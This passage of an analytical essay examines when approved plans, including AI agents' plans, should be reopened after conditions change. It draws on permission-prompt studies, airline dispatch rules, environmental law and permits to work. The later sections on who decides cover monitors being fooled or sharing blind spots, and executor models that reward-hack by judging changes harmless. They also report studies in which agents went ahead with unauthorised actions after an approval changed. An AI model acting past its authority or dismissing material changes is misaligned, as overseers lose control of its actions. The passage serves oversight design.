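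When prompts do appear, users approve 97 per cent of them, up from 93 per cent in Anthropic's earlier article. Most of these commands are probably routine, so many of the approvals are sensible, as were many of the doctors' overrides. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 per cent of the whole plans Claude Code presents, which is more relevant to stale approvals. People apparently read plans more closely than single commands. But some rejections probably mean only that the user wants a different approach, and users would presumably reject fewer of the plans they had already approved once.

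In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle such requests. They interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim them | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |
| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
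| They look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges | 76.6% |
| They look harder at unexpected requests | 63.6% |

These answers are self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that they understate the share of people who have become less careful. The answers also fit poorly with the finding that 13.6 per cent of testers refused a dangerous command, though the testers were different people with less at stake. If three quarters of practitioners do look harder at risky requests, a re-review that clearly states what has changed might get more attention than the average prompt.

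*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, deleting or leaking files, or of flaws that could let them do so. The way users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the 290. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't tell the user enough to judge the action, with a few reports in both groups. In some of the 290 reports, the user approved an action expecting one thing and the agent did another, which also happened to one interviewee.

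A prompt to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but gives the agent permission to do whatever the script contains. More attention from the reviewer wouldn't have helped much, because the prompt didn't show what the script would do. A re-review has the same weakness if it shows the clinic's reviewer only the original plan, which hasn't changed since Thursday.

The reports can't show how often any of this happens, because people who lose files are more likely to write about it than people whose sessions were uneventful, and nobody knows the total number of sessions. Reviewers are also only part of the problem. Of the 290 reports, 168 describe incidents that mistakes by the model contributed to, and 218 describe incidents that failures in the surrounding software contributed to.

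Zhong and colleagues built a file system that avoids many of the questions by keeping an agent's changes apart from the real files until the user reviews them together at the end. In 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less. This approach suits work that can wait in draft form. The clinic could copy its database on Friday and have somebody inspect the copy, but leaving the receptionists without an appointment book for a night has real effects that can't be held back for review.

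### Asking again about an approved plan

Nobody in these studies had to reconsider a plan they had already approved. The programmers and testers were approving something for the first time, and the doctors and nurses were responding to alerts about patients. The results show that people can become very bad at answering repeated questions, but don't give a rate the clinic could use in its own calculations.

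Re-reviews should be rarer than permission prompts, which helps reviewers pay attention. A well-designed trigger might send the clinic's reviewer one request a month, while a programmer may answer 50 prompts in an afternoon. But the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so rarity alone doesn't guarantee attention. A re-review request also has to look different from routine business, and it can easily start with the fact that has changed since the approval.

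The first approval could help or hinder the second review. The reviewer already knows the plan and may quickly see why opening on Saturday night ruins it. Or the reviewer may remember having found the plan sound and confirm it without much thought. Yan's experiment offers slight evidence of how firmly people hold to earlier answers. Before the simulated day, participants said how they would want the assistant to handle some example actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" about an overreach action later received a prompt for it. The participant approved in 24 of those cases, although the only change was that the question was no longer hypothetical.

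An organisation could measure its own reviewers by copying the vendor's method. It could occasionally send a reviewer a real plan with an invented material change, such as a clinic that has decided to open, and make sure the answer affects nothing. Other planted cases could contain only a harmless change, to measure how often reviewers stop a sound plan. Fifty planted cases with a material change would give a rough estimate. If reviewers caught 40 of them, their true detection rate would probably lie between 67 and 89 per cent, which is precise enough to tell whether they are closer to the 90 per cent assumed for the clinic or to the 13.6 per cent in Anthropic's test.

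## Rules for reopening approvals in aviation, environmental law and hazardous work

Airlines, government agencies and industrial sites were deciding when to reopen approved plans long before anyone handed plans to software. Their rules, often made after an accident or a lawsuit, show what they chose but not whether it worked. The rules are still useful here because they cover reviewing a plan again after it has been approved, which none of the experiments on alarms and permission prompts did.

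### Two signatures on a flight

A scheduled US airline flight needs approval from both its captain and a dispatcher, who plans flights from the ground and follows their progress. *Dispatching and Flight Release Rules*, from the US government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), sets out the requirements as they stood in July 2026. The dispatcher must specifically authorise each flight, and both the captain and the dispatcher must sign a dispatch release, which they may do only if both believe the flight will be safe.

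The release depends on checkable conditions, much like the clinic's. The plane must be airworthy and have enough fuel to reach its destination, continue to the most distant alternate airport on the release, and then fly for another 45 minutes. For a flight on instruments, weather reports or forecasts must also indicate that conditions at the destination will be good enough when the plane is due to arrive.

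The weather condition differs from the clinic's conditions because it concerns the future, so a storm forecast is enough to make it fail. Regulators also include weather in the list of conditions for every flight, so no individual dispatcher has to think of it.

The rules also build in a safety margin. The fuel calculation has to allow for forecast winds, expected traffic delays and a possible missed approach. On some long flights, the airline must also plan for winds 5 per cent stronger than forecast. A slightly stronger headwind then doesn't reopen the release, because the fuel on board already covers it. The clinic could likewise require more disk space than the copy needs, as long as the server has it to spare.

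A plane can take off with certain instruments out of order if they are on a minimum equipment list that the regulator has approved for that plane and the crew follows the list's conditions. The list can't include equipment that is essential for safety under all operating conditions. This amounts to sorting harmless changes from material ones in advance, without the pressure of a delayed flight.

### Either person can reopen the release

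The dispatcher and the captain must both agree to a flight before it leaves. Under eCFR's *Flight Operations*, the dispatcher must cancel the flight or dispatch it again if either of them thinks it can't operate safely as released.

This makes the trigger more sensitive than it would be with one person. Suppose the captain and dispatcher each notice 60 per cent of material changes and wrongly object to 5 per cent of sound flights. If their judgements are independent, between them they notice 84 per cent of material changes and object to almost 10 per cent of sound flights. In practice they see much of the same information, so the gain is probably smaller.

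The dispatcher also has to tell the captain during the flight about bad weather and faulty facilities that may affect safety, though the captain can look for such news too. The agents in LiveGeo had to look for it themselves and mostly didn't.

### How long a release lasts

A domestic flight that stops at an airport named in its release may continue on the same release if it stays no more than an hour. After that, the dispatcher has to authorise it again. For flag operations, which are mainly international, the limit is six hours.

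Neither limit seems to be based on how fast conditions change. By the formula used earlier for expiry dates, a limit six times as long makes sense only if material changes happen about a sixth as often, or if the airline accepts about six times the risk. It seems unlikely that weather is six times as stable on international routes. The limit is also counted from when the plane lands rather than from when the dispatcher collected the weather reports, so a domestic plane could fly for five hours, stop for 50 minutes and take off again on a release nearly six hours old. This is tolerable because the dispatcher monitors the flight throughout, so the time limit is only a backstop.

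Holdover time is the estimated period for which de-icing fluid keeps frost, ice and snow off a plane. It starts when the final application of fluid begins. The airline must support its holdover timetable with data that the regulator accepts, and crews have a procedure for lengthening or shortening the time as conditions change.

A plane may still be able to leave after its maximum holdover time runs out if someone inspects the wings and other critical surfaces within the five minutes before take-off, usually from outside the plane, and finds them clean. The crew can also use another approved method of checking or have the plane de-iced again. An organisation could treat expired approvals in the same way, checking first and repeating the full review only if necessary. This would avoid many needless re-reviews, but only if the check is as direct as looking at a wing. An inspector will see ice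 whatever caused it, but the clinic's automatic recheck covers only four conditions.

### News that arrives in flight

Once a plane is in the air, turning back or landing elsewhere has risks of its own. The captain may not continue towards an airport if either the captain or the dispatcher thinks the flight can't finish safely, unless the captain believes there is no safer course. Continuing then counts as an emergency, in which the captain may break the normal rules as far as safety requires. The captain must explain the decision in a written report within ten days of returning to base.

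Some changes require amending only part of the release. If the forecast at the alternate airport becomes too poor, the flight can't continue as released, but the release may be amended en route to name another suitable airport within fuel range. Whoever amends it must record the change, and the rest of the release stays in force.

On extended flights, before the plane enters the part of the route far from suitable airports, the airline must review the weather at the alternate airports the flight depends on and tell the crew what has changed since dispatch. If an alternate airport no longer qualifies, the flight may continue only after an amendment adds a replacement. The check comes just before the plane loses its easier options, as would a check before deleting the clinic's old database.

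A new weather report has a different effect once the landing is under way. A pilot normally can't begin the final approach if the reported visibility is below the minimum, but a pilot who has already begun it when a worse report arrives may continue down to a set height. To go lower, the pilot must be in a position to land normally and see enough of the runway or its lights, because by then what the pilot can see is better evidence than the report. This suggests separate rules for the clinic before and during the move, since a warning that should delay the start may not justify stopping when the copy is nearly complete.

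### Elk Creek Dam and the test for new information

Environmental approvals can last for decades, so the facts have far more time to change. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires US federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any major action that significantly affects the environment. Agencies have to study the consequences, but they still choose what to do. The Act doesn't expressly cover new information that appears after an agency has decided.

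*Marsh v. Oregon Natural Resources Council* (1989) is the leading U.S. Supreme Court ruling on such information. The Army Corps of Engineers was building a dam on Elk Creek in Oregon, which flows into one of the country's best fishing rivers. The Corps had completed an impact statement in 1971 and a supplement in 1980. Four Oregon groups sued in 1985, arguing that two later documents required a second supplement. One was an internal memo by two state biologists who feared the dam would harm fish. The other was a soil survey that might mean the water would be muddier than the Corps had predicted.

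The Court unanimously rejected the claim, but it held that an agency must keep considering new information after it approves a project. The agency must write a supplement if part of the major federal action still lies ahead and the new information shows that this part will affect the environment in a significant manner, or to a significant extent, that the agency hasn't already considered. The justices warned that a duty to reopen the statement for every new fact would leave agencies "always awaiting updated information only to find the new information outdated" by the time they decided. A review queue that produces its own new cases poses the same danger.

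In response to the lawsuit, the Corps had written a short report on the new information instead of a full supplement. The biologists estimated that if the river were one degree Celsius warmer in January, 60 to 80 per cent fewer young salmon would survive. State scientists later lowered this estimate to between 30 and 40 per cent. The Corps found a noticeable temperature rise only in July, August and December, and never more than 0.6 degrees. It added that the dam could offset the effect by reducing floods and releasing cooler water.

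The memo also suggested that another new dam nearby had contributed to a fish disease that killed an estimated 76 per cent of one salmon run before it could spawn. The Corps answered that a third dam had caused no similar outbreak and that some salmon had died without spawning even before the suspect dam closed. Two outside experts hired by the Corps found serious faults in the study the memo relied on.

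The justices accepted that the Corps would have needed a supplement if everything in the two documents had been new and accurate. An agency can therefore find a change immaterial because the information is old, wrong or unimportant. The clinic's software would treat a mistaken calendar entry the same way as a real decision to open.

The Corps' report is a useful middle step between an automatic recheck and a re-review. People with the right knowledge examined whether the change mattered, without repeating the whole decision, and wrote down their reasons so others could test them. Similarly, a technician at the clinic could find out whether the generator covers the server before anyone wakes the reviewer.

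The Court was less convincing when it took the biologists' failure to promptly tell the Corps about their concerns as a sign that the concerns were not very serious. People who learn something new often don't know which approvals depend on it. For example, the person who decides to open the clinic on Saturday may never have heard of the database move.

We can't tell from the dam's later history who was right about the fish. According to the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Elk Creek*, construction stopped in 1988 after years of litigation, when the dam was a third of its planned height, and the Corps cut a notch through it in 2008. The appeals court had also ruled that the Corps hadn't properly studied the combined effect of all three dams in the area, and the Corps didn't contest that finding in the Supreme Court. That was a fault in the original approval rather than staleness. Oregon Wild,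 a group that campaigned against the dam, reports that the Corps completed a second supplement in 1991 after all and decided the next year to finish building.

### What later courts have counted as significant

Federal courts have applied the *Marsh* test in cases about owls, airports and pipelines, and most have upheld the agency's refusal to write a supplement. Smith and Kanatas reviewed 25 years of these decisions in *Acting with No Regret* (2014). Both were lawyers at the US nuclear regulator, which must itself respond to demands for supplements, but they wrote in a personal capacity.

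Most appeals courts ask whether the new information presents a "seriously different picture of the environmental impact" or reveals an effect that nobody had analysed. This hardly defines "significant" any better than the original word did. The cases are more informative:

| New information | What the agency did | Result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger evidence that logging threatened the northern spotted owl | Kept impact statements written between 1979 and 1983 | It should have written a supplement |
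| A warning that a dam would bring an invasive mussel into a river | Consulted an employee, who expected the mussel to arrive anyway | The agency had to look harder |
| Building projects and water studies near an airport | Relied on what it already knew | No supplement, because much of the information wasn't new |
| Risks in drilling a gas pipeline under a river | Answered the concerns in its final statement and added conditions | No supplement, although the information was new and environmentally significant |

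In the owl case, the agency argued that the new plans it was already preparing would deal with the evidence. The court noted that the plans had been due in 1990 and were still unfinished when it ruled in 1993. Leaving a change for the next scheduled review makes sense only if the review will happen before the change causes harm.

Smith and Kanatas found that the agency's response often decides the case. Agencies do better in court when they document their review, use established experts, address the new information directly and explain their reasons. Courts can check these steps more easily than they can judge fish biology, so the results show which decisions were defensible but are weak evidence of which were correct.

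Courts also usually dismiss new information that is vague or speculative. When the Supreme Court decided *Marsh*, the government's list of factors for judging significance included how uncertain the possible effects were, so more uncertainty could make a change more significant, but courts have seldom given the list serious attention. A rule that counted only established facts would exclude a storm warning until the power failed, even where the cost rule would justify calling the reviewer.

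### Once the approved action is over

Under *Marsh*, the duty to update an impact statement lasts only while some of the action it covers remains to be taken. The U.S. Supreme Court applied this limit in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (*Norton v. SUWA*) in 2004. According to Environmental Law Reporter's 2004 summary of the case, conservationists wanted the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, to consider updating its impact statement because off-road vehicle use had increased. The Court held that the action covered by the statement was the approval of a land use plan. The Bureau had already approved the plan, so no action remained that could require an update.

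While the case was pending, Yost and Widman (2004) argued the opposite in *The "Action-Forcing" Requirements of NEPA and Ongoing Actions of the Federal Government*. They pointed out that many federal actions are continuous rather than single events, and that circumstances can change a great deal while an agency carries out a plan.

The disagreement is about what the approval covers. If a reviewer approves one database move, the approved action is unfinished until the move is complete. But suppose the reviewer approves a standing rule that the agent may delete any file nobody has opened for a year. On the reasoning in *SUWA*, the approved action is adopting the rule, which is over at once, so later events wouldn't reopen the approval. That is acceptable if each deletion gets its own check. Otherwise, the approval could become less and less justified over the years without anything triggering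 a new review.

The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, used to publish rules on impact statements for the whole federal government. These rules expressly required agencies to write a supplement when there were significant new circumstances or information. The Council removed the rules in 2025, so agencies now rely on the Act, court decisions and their own procedures.

The duty probably survives, because the justices in *Marsh* derived it from the Act's purpose of preventing uninformed action and cited the Council's rules as support. But there is no longer a government-wide text that states when the duty applies, so agencies can now word the trigger differently.

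### Four triggers for protected species

A federal agency must consult the Fish and Wildlife Service or the National Marine Fisheries Service before doing anything that may affect a protected species. The service it consults writes an opinion on the likely effects. If the service expects the project to harm or kill some animals unintentionally, it also states how much of this harm, called incidental take, the project is allowed to cause.

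As of August 2026, the regulation in the eCFR lists four triggers for repeating this consultation. They apply only while the agency running the project still has some discretion over it.

| Trigger | Closest equivalent at the clinic |
|---|---|
| The project causes more incidental take than the statement allows | Free space falls below 200 GB |
| New information reveals effects on the species or its habitat that the agencies hadn't considered, or effects on a greater scale | A storm warning |
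| The agency modifies the project in a way that causes an effect nobody considered | Somebody edits the plan |
| The government protects another species or habitat that the project may affect | New rules on patient data take effect |

The first trigger is a fixed limit, and the agency must restart consultation immediately when the project exceeds it. Counting dead animals is often impractical, so the wildlife agency may set the limit on something else, such as the area of habitat affected. It then has to explain how that measure relates to the harm and why a direct count isn't practical, and set a clear standard for when the project has exceeded the limit. The clinic's software also relies on indirect evidence, since a calendar entry only suggests that the building is empty. Recording why the entry suggests this would help a later reader see when it no longer does.

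The second trigger covers changes that nobody specified in advance, and it is more sensitive than the test in *Marsh*. The new information only has to reveal effects that "may affect" the species in a way or to an extent not considered before, whereas a supplement requires a significant effect on the environment. The fourth trigger can apply even when nothing has changed in the forest or the river, because the law now gives more weight to animals that were already there.

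A change in procedure doesn't necessarily reopen earlier reviews. When the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service published revised consultation rules in 2019, it stated that they were not intended to require earlier consultations to be reevaluated. An organisation that changes its approval rules must likewise decide whether to reopen approvals that haven't yet taken effect. Reopening all of them would create a sudden backlog, but reopening none would be hard to defend if the old rules were dangerous.

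The wording on who must request a new consultation has also changed. In the earlier version that FindLaw reproduces, either the agency running the project or the wildlife agency had to do so. The text in force in August 2026 names only the agency running the project, which is also the agency that a new consultation would delay.

### The Cottonwood dispute

A lawsuit over the Canada lynx led Congress to narrow the fourth trigger. In 2007, the Forest Service added rules for protecting lynx to its forest plans. Two years later, the Fish and Wildlife Service greatly enlarged the lynx's protected habitat, adding national forest land. The Forest Service declined to consult again about its plans. In *Cottonwood Environmental Law Center v. U.S. Forest Service* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that it had to. The Forest Service, citing *SUWA*, had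 argued that its plans were finished, but the court found that the agency still had control over how to apply them.

The Forest Service and its supporters in Congress feared having to repeat many consultations. Forest plans cover large areas and stay in use for many years, so each newly protected species could reopen several plans and delay logging and fire prevention. The agency and its supporters also argued that much of the work would be redundant because each logging or fire-prevention project already goes through its own consultation.

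Congress responded with a law in March 2018, which the eCFR cites in its text of the exception. Under the exception, when the government protects another species or habitat, an agency doesn't have to consult again about a land management plan it has already adopted. It still has to address the effects of individual projects in separate consultations.

For national forests, the exception ends once the plan is 15 years old and five years have passed since the 2018 law or the new protection, whichever came later. If a species gained protection in 2024, the five-year period would end in 2029, but a forest plan adopted in 2015 would keep the exception until it was 15 years old, in 2030. The exception for Bureau of Land Management plans has no time limit.

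This is a more careful response to overload than making the trigger less sensitive, because Congress removed one check where a later check on the actual project should cover the same change. The weakness is that small effects can add up. Twenty logging projects might each look harmless to the lynx but together remove too much of its habitat, and a review of the whole plan is the natural place to notice this. Software testing has the same problem when two changes are tested separately but not together.

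Congress did not change the second trigger, so new information can still reopen a plan. In January 2021, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service and National Marine Fisheries Service proposed extending the exception to new information about these plans, but the regulation in force in August 2026 has no exception for new information. It remains unclear whether the ruling would have reopened as many plans as feared, because the law changed before anyone could count how many it reopened and how many of those needed changing.

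### Permits to work

A permit to work is a document that allows a team to do a dangerous job, such as welding near fuel tanks, at a stated place and time. Muro reports that the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, emphasises in its guidance that issuing a permit doesn't by itself make a job safe. The guidance links the permit to the hazards, the precautions and the people responsible. If relevant conditions change, somebody may need to withdraw the permit, review the situation and issue a new or amended permit.

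Permits for hazardous work usually have an end time, often the end of a shift. If a job runs over, a supervisor has to extend or replace the permit, and the outgoing team tells the incoming one what state the work is in. When work has to pause, the supervisor can suspend the permit and have someone check the site before the team starts again.

Handover matters because a half-finished job can be more dangerous than one nobody has started. In 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people. The public inquiry concluded that the night shift had probably restarted a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance, even though paperwork for that job existed.

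The same could happen when software puts an AI agent's plan on hold. Suppose the clinic's executor copies the database, then stops to wait for a reviewer. The receptionists and any other agents wouldn't see an "on hold" mark in the reviewer's queue, so they need to be told that the new copy exists but isn't in use. Otherwise somebody may start entering bookings in the wrong database.

### Who judges, and what happens in the meantime

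The four systems differ most in who makes the first judgement and in whether work continues while people argue about it.

| | Who first judges whether a change matters | Who can challenge the judgement | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline release | The captain and the dispatcher | Either one can stop the other from going ahead | The plane stays on the ground, or diverts unless continuing is safer |
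| Environmental impact statement | The agency running the project | Affected groups can sue, but courts defer to the agency's experts | Work can continue unless a court stops it |
| Species consultation | The agency running the project | Affected groups can sue | The agency must avoid irreversible commitments during a new consultation |
| Permit to work | Usually the supervisor who issued it | Usually the workers, who can stop and raise a concern | The work stops |

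The aviation and permit rules favour stopping, at least before the work begins. A delayed flight or a pause in welding usually does little harm compared with an accident. Environmental law lets more work continue, partly because stopping a half-built dam costs a great deal and any opponent can file a lawsuit. But if construction continues during a long dispute, fewer choices remain and a later ruling can do less good. The compromise in the species rules would suit many AI plans. The executor could continue with reversible steps, such as copying a database, and hold the irreversible ones.

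The deference courts show to agencies in the *Marsh* line of cases doesn't transfer easily to software. Courts defer because the agency employs specialists and has to leave a written record of their reasoning. If an executor reports only "change judged harmless", a reviewer has no reasoning to examine. How far anyone should trust such a judgement depends on who or what makes it.

Hardly any of these rules come with outcome data. Scheduled airline flights have very few accidents, but good aircraft, training and air traffic control all contribute, and nobody has compared similar airlines with and without the redispatch rules. The court cases leave out changes that nobody noticed and disputes that nobody took to court. Airlines could supply better evidence because they have to record every amendment made to a release in flight and report every use of emergency authority. A researcher with access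 to those records could find out how often releases are reopened, which changes cause this, and how often the original plan would still have been safe.

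## Who should decide whether a change is material

Suppose the storm warning comes out at four on Saturday afternoon, a few hours before the clinic's move. Something has to detect the warning, somebody has to judge whether it matters, and the executor has to do something in the meantime. These jobs need different abilities. A weather feed can detect the warning with no information about the database, but judging it takes knowledge of the plan, the building and the reviewer's reasons. As Muro advises, the clinic can decide on Thursday what the executor should do while it is unclear whether a warning matters.

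The software in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* can answer an agent's request with "hold" when a required condition is unresolved, or "escalate" when somebody with authority has to decide. The action can't go ahead in either case.

An organisation can also let more people pause a plan than restart it. A receptionist or the executor might pause the clinic's move, while only the reviewer or someone of equal authority could restart it. However, anyone who wants the move to fail could abuse this by reporting one doubtful problem after another. The same paper calls this an authority-denial attack. It suggests stopping at once on strong evidence, such as a failed integrity check, and looking for a second source when the evidence is ambiguous.

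### Two meanings of "material"

A change is material if it removes the justification for an approval. This can mean either that something the reviewer relied on is no longer true (the reliance meaning) or that a reasonable reviewer who knew about the change would have decided differently (the decision meaning).

The clinic's decision to open on Saturday night is material under both meanings, but the two give different results for the storm. On Saturday afternoon, all four conditions still hold and the power is on. The reviewer may have relied on the power staying on without saying so, but a storm warning only makes that less likely. Under the reliance meaning, the storm becomes material only when the power fails, possibly halfway through the copy.

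Under the decision meaning of "material", whether a change is material depends on the chance of failure. In the invented figures used earlier, a failed move costs $5,000 and postponing costs $500, so a reasonable reviewer would postpone if the chance of failure were above 10 per cent. With no generator and a 20 per cent chance of a power cut during the copy, the expected loss is $1,000, so the storm is material. A generator that works 95 times in 100 would cut the chance of failure to 1 per cent and the expected loss to $50, and the storm would no longer be material.

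This 10 per cent is the minimum risk that justifies postponing once somebody has checked the facts. The 1.5 per cent threshold for calling a rested reviewer is the minimum chance that the check will reveal a risk that high.

The meanings can also differ in the other direction. Suppose the reviewer approved Saturday as the date because a particular technician would be on duty, and an equally experienced colleague then takes the shift. Something the reviewer relied on is now false, but a reasonable reviewer would still approve the date.

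The reliance meaning is easier for software to test, and it protects the reviewer's own priorities. A judge who doesn't care about fair rotas might find it reasonable to give one technician a third weekend in a row. But the storm counts as material before it does damage only under the decision meaning. The better standard is probably whether a reasonable person with this reviewer's stated aims would now decide otherwise. A false assumption would be grounds for asking that question.

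*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* similarly distinguishes authorization-relevant changes from authority-material ones. A change is authorization-relevant if it could affect the evidence, rules or conditions behind an agent's permissions, and authority-material only if reassessing them alters what the agent may do. The software finds candidate changes by following links that somebody has declared between facts and permissions. In one test it correctly ignores a new colour theme on a dashboard, but it would also ignore the storm if nobody had linked the weather to the move.

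### The executor

One reason to let the executor decide is that it has information about which step comes next, what it has already read and what it is about to change. According to Surapani and colleagues, controls close to the model have the most information about the task but are easier to bypass, while controls close to the server are harder to bypass but may receive only a valid login and a request.

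Letting the executor decide is a problem because it has a task to finish. Surapani and colleagues point to research on reward hacking, in which a trained system meets the objective its developers measured but defeats the one they intended. Training that rewards completed moves could favour an executor that judges storms harmless. They also see a circularity in letting a model write the rules that will govern it, because a manipulated prompt could then widen the model's authority.

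Santos-Grueiro tested how five models behave when an approval or a fact behind it changes before they act. The prompt stated the authorisation rule, and 18 tasks varied what changed and whether the model received a notice. With a timely notice, GPT, Fable and Sonnet avoided nearly all unauthorised actions, and Qwen and Gemma avoided fewer. Without one, all five mostly completed the task with unauthorised actions, even when an available lookup would have revealed the change. This fits the earlier evidence that agents seldom check again.

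The executor's reports still matter. Because it is set up to complete its task, a report that its own plan should stop deserves much more attention than an assurance that all is well. The clinic could therefore let the executor pause the move but not dismiss a change that something else has flagged.

### A separate monitoring model

A second model is not responsible for completing the move. It can read a storm warning in ordinary language, recognize that the storm could affect the power supply, and keep doing this all night without tiring. Neither the four conditions nor the reviewer can do all of this.

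However, the monitor may overlook the same changes as the executor. Suppose each model overlooks 30 per cent of material changes. If their mistakes are independent, both overlook only 9 per cent. If the monitor overlooks 80 per cent of the changes that the executor overlooked, both overlook 24 per cent, so the monitor adds little. Running the monitor as a separate program doesn't make its mistakes independent. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* warns that shared infrastructure, administrators, data sources or ways of failing can undo the separation.

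Giving the monitor different information may help more than using a different model. A monitor from another company would still miss the storm if it read only the clinic's ticket and calendar, whereas a copy of the executor's model with a weather feed might catch it. The clinic can also ask the monitor what the change could break without showing it the executor's opinion. That might reduce the error Anthropic found in its classifier, which often recognised a danger but wrongly treated the action as something the user had approved.

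In the design that paper proposes, monitors supply evidence but don't grant permission. This limits the harm when an attacker fools a monitor into reporting that everything is fine, but not the harm from a monitor that reports nothing.

### Conditions fixed at approval

With fixed conditions, everyone knows on Thursday what would stop the move on Saturday. The software can't decide to make an exception, and checking the conditions takes none of the reviewer's attention. Two proposals from 2026 show how extensively fixed conditions can be used.

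Santos-Grueiro's commit-time authorization checks an approval at the moment the action takes effect. The software must then have at least one complete justification, which consists of:

- a permission still in force for this exact action
- current values for the facts that the permission depends on
- confirmation that any required earlier steps are finished
- a match between the approved action and the one about to run
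- a route to the action that nobody has cancelled.

The same approval must be in force and cover the current version. Suppose approval 3 covers a change to version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket moves to version 8, and somebody gives approval 4 for the new version and then withdraws it. Approval 3 is still in force, and version 8 is current. Software that checked those two facts separately could go ahead, although no approval in force covers version 8.

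Santos-Grueiro tested this with coding agents that fixed a bug and then published the result. In 12 runs, somebody silently withdrew permission to publish to the live system. A check on the code alone let all 12 publications through, while the full check stopped them all. In 11 of the 12 runs with the full check, the agent published to a test area instead, for which it had separate permission. The release instructions named that fallback, so the agents didn't have to invent it. The extra check added less than a millisecond on average to a process of about 50 milliseconds.

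Santos-Grueiro also gives machine-checked proofs, but their guarantee doesn't cover facts that the policy omits, which could include the weather. The clinic's move takes effect in more than one step, so the software would have to check before switching reception to the new copy and again before deleting the old database.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* assigns a new version number to each change in an agent's authority. In its example, an agent receives authorisation for a trade under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then lowers the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. The order now needs fresh authorisation, even though nobody has edited the policy or the order.

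The paper also separates evidence that is no longer valid from evidence that no longer applies. A test of a trading agent in calm markets remains an accurate record during a crash, but it no longer supports letting the agent trade alone. Similarly, a practice run on a copy of the clinic's database on a calm Tuesday is weak evidence about a night with failing power. This distinction makes it possible to account for the storm without treating any recorded fact as false, provided somebody records that the practice run supports the plan only in calm weather.

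The author tested the software on scripted scenarios in simulated trading. When the market left the range covered by earlier tests, the agent's limit fell from $10,000 to $1,000 and it lost permission for live trades. The agent regained its authority when the market recovered. The software also rejected an order authorised before a change, and nothing reached the simulated broker. These tests show that the software follows its author's rules, but they don't compare it with a competing system.

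Suppose an $8,000 order is within the agent's $10,000 limit but loses its own compliance clearance. The agent's general authority hasn't changed, so its version number stays the same. The paper proposes a second number to catch such cases, which would matter a lot for human approvals, but does not implement it.

Another test applied two policies to identical facts about a market change. The cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and banned live trades, while the tolerant one allowed live trades up to $5,000. Under fixed rules, a human still judges whether a change is material, but that human is whoever wrote the policy, who decided earlier and without knowing about this particular change.

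### The original reviewer

Unlike a list of conditions, the reviewer can supply reasons nobody wrote down and has the authority to change the decision. If the clinic chose Saturday because a nervous practice manager wanted the move finished before an inspection, the reviewer may be the only person who remembers.

The reviewer's attention is the obvious problem. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people who use an agent for their own work are also expected to supervise it, often with poor tools. The position paper draws on older automation research showing that people who see a machine's decision before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. It also draws on the "irony of automation", which Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a machine does, the less practised its operator is when it needs help. A very selective trigger could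 have this effect too. It would spare the reviewer's attention, but the reviewer might barely remember the server when a plan finally came back for review.

Surapani and colleagues warn that too much reauthorisation causes fatigue and leads people to grant broad permissions such as "remember my approval", while too little lets outdated authority stand. A reviewer who grants a broad permission to stop the questions also removes the check from later plans, so a trigger that fires too often can lead to stale approvals. Their paper is a literature review and gives no measured rate at which reauthorisation starts to do more harm than good.

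They do suggest matching the check to the risk. Low-risk reading would go ahead and be logged, medium-risk work would get an automatic check at the server, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders would go back to the person who delegated the task. They also want approval requests to show the exact action, the data involved and what influenced the request, and to offer choices beyond yes and no, such as approving once or narrowing the permission.

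For a re-review, the clinic should add the reasons from Thursday and ask the reviewer what they think of the change before showing them the monitor's verdict. Reviewing one change is a much smaller task than supervising an agent all day, so the findings on fatigue may overstate the difficulty, but the reviewer still has to be alert.

### Someone who gains nothing by approval

The reviewer may also want the plan to go ahead. Suppose the reviewer is the manager who ordered the move, and a delay would cost the manager's budget the full $500. A failed move would also cost that budget $500, a tenth of the $5,000, because patients and receptionists would bear the rest. The manager therefore has no financial reason to postpone, even if the move is certain to fail. For the clinic as a whole, postponing is right if the chance of failure is above 10 per cent.

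The argument for separating reviewers from people who gain by approval is that those people have a conflict of interest. Mitchell and colleagues describe this conflict in users who oversee an agent while pursuing their own goal. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization* notes that organisations have long divided duties among people, and that software can do the same by requiring independent approval. Neither paper tests whether a disinterested reviewer makes better decisions about changed plans.

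An independent person may instead be too cautious. A safety officer who answers for failures but not for delays has a reason to postpone at the slightest risk, so the officer should answer for both or neither. An outsider also knows less and may take longer to reach, which is a serious drawback when a plan can't wait.

But the outsider can get the facts about the generator from the technician and the aims from the original reviewer's notes. An independent decision is most worthwhile when the action is irreversible, the reviewer has a stake in it, or the reviewer and the technician disagree. It isn't worth people's time for an ordinary question about disk space.

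### A layered arrangement at the clinic

No candidate does all the jobs well, so the clinic could divide them. Software would decide cases covered by the listed conditions, a separate model would screen other changes, and a person would decide cases that are uncertain or irreversible.

| Event | Software on listed conditions | Separate assessor | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note on the ticket | All hold | Dismisses it | No call |
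| Free space falls to 250 GB | All hold | Dismisses it | No call |
| Clinic decides to open | One fails, and the software cancels the move | Not needed | Chooses a new date in working hours |
| Calendar doesn't respond | Holds the move and tries again | Not needed | Gets a call if the calendar is still down at the start time |
| Storm warning | All hold | Asks the technician about the generator | Gets a call if there is no generator or no answer |
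| Lease on the old server extended | All hold | Flags it if the reason for the move is on record | Decides whether to go ahead |
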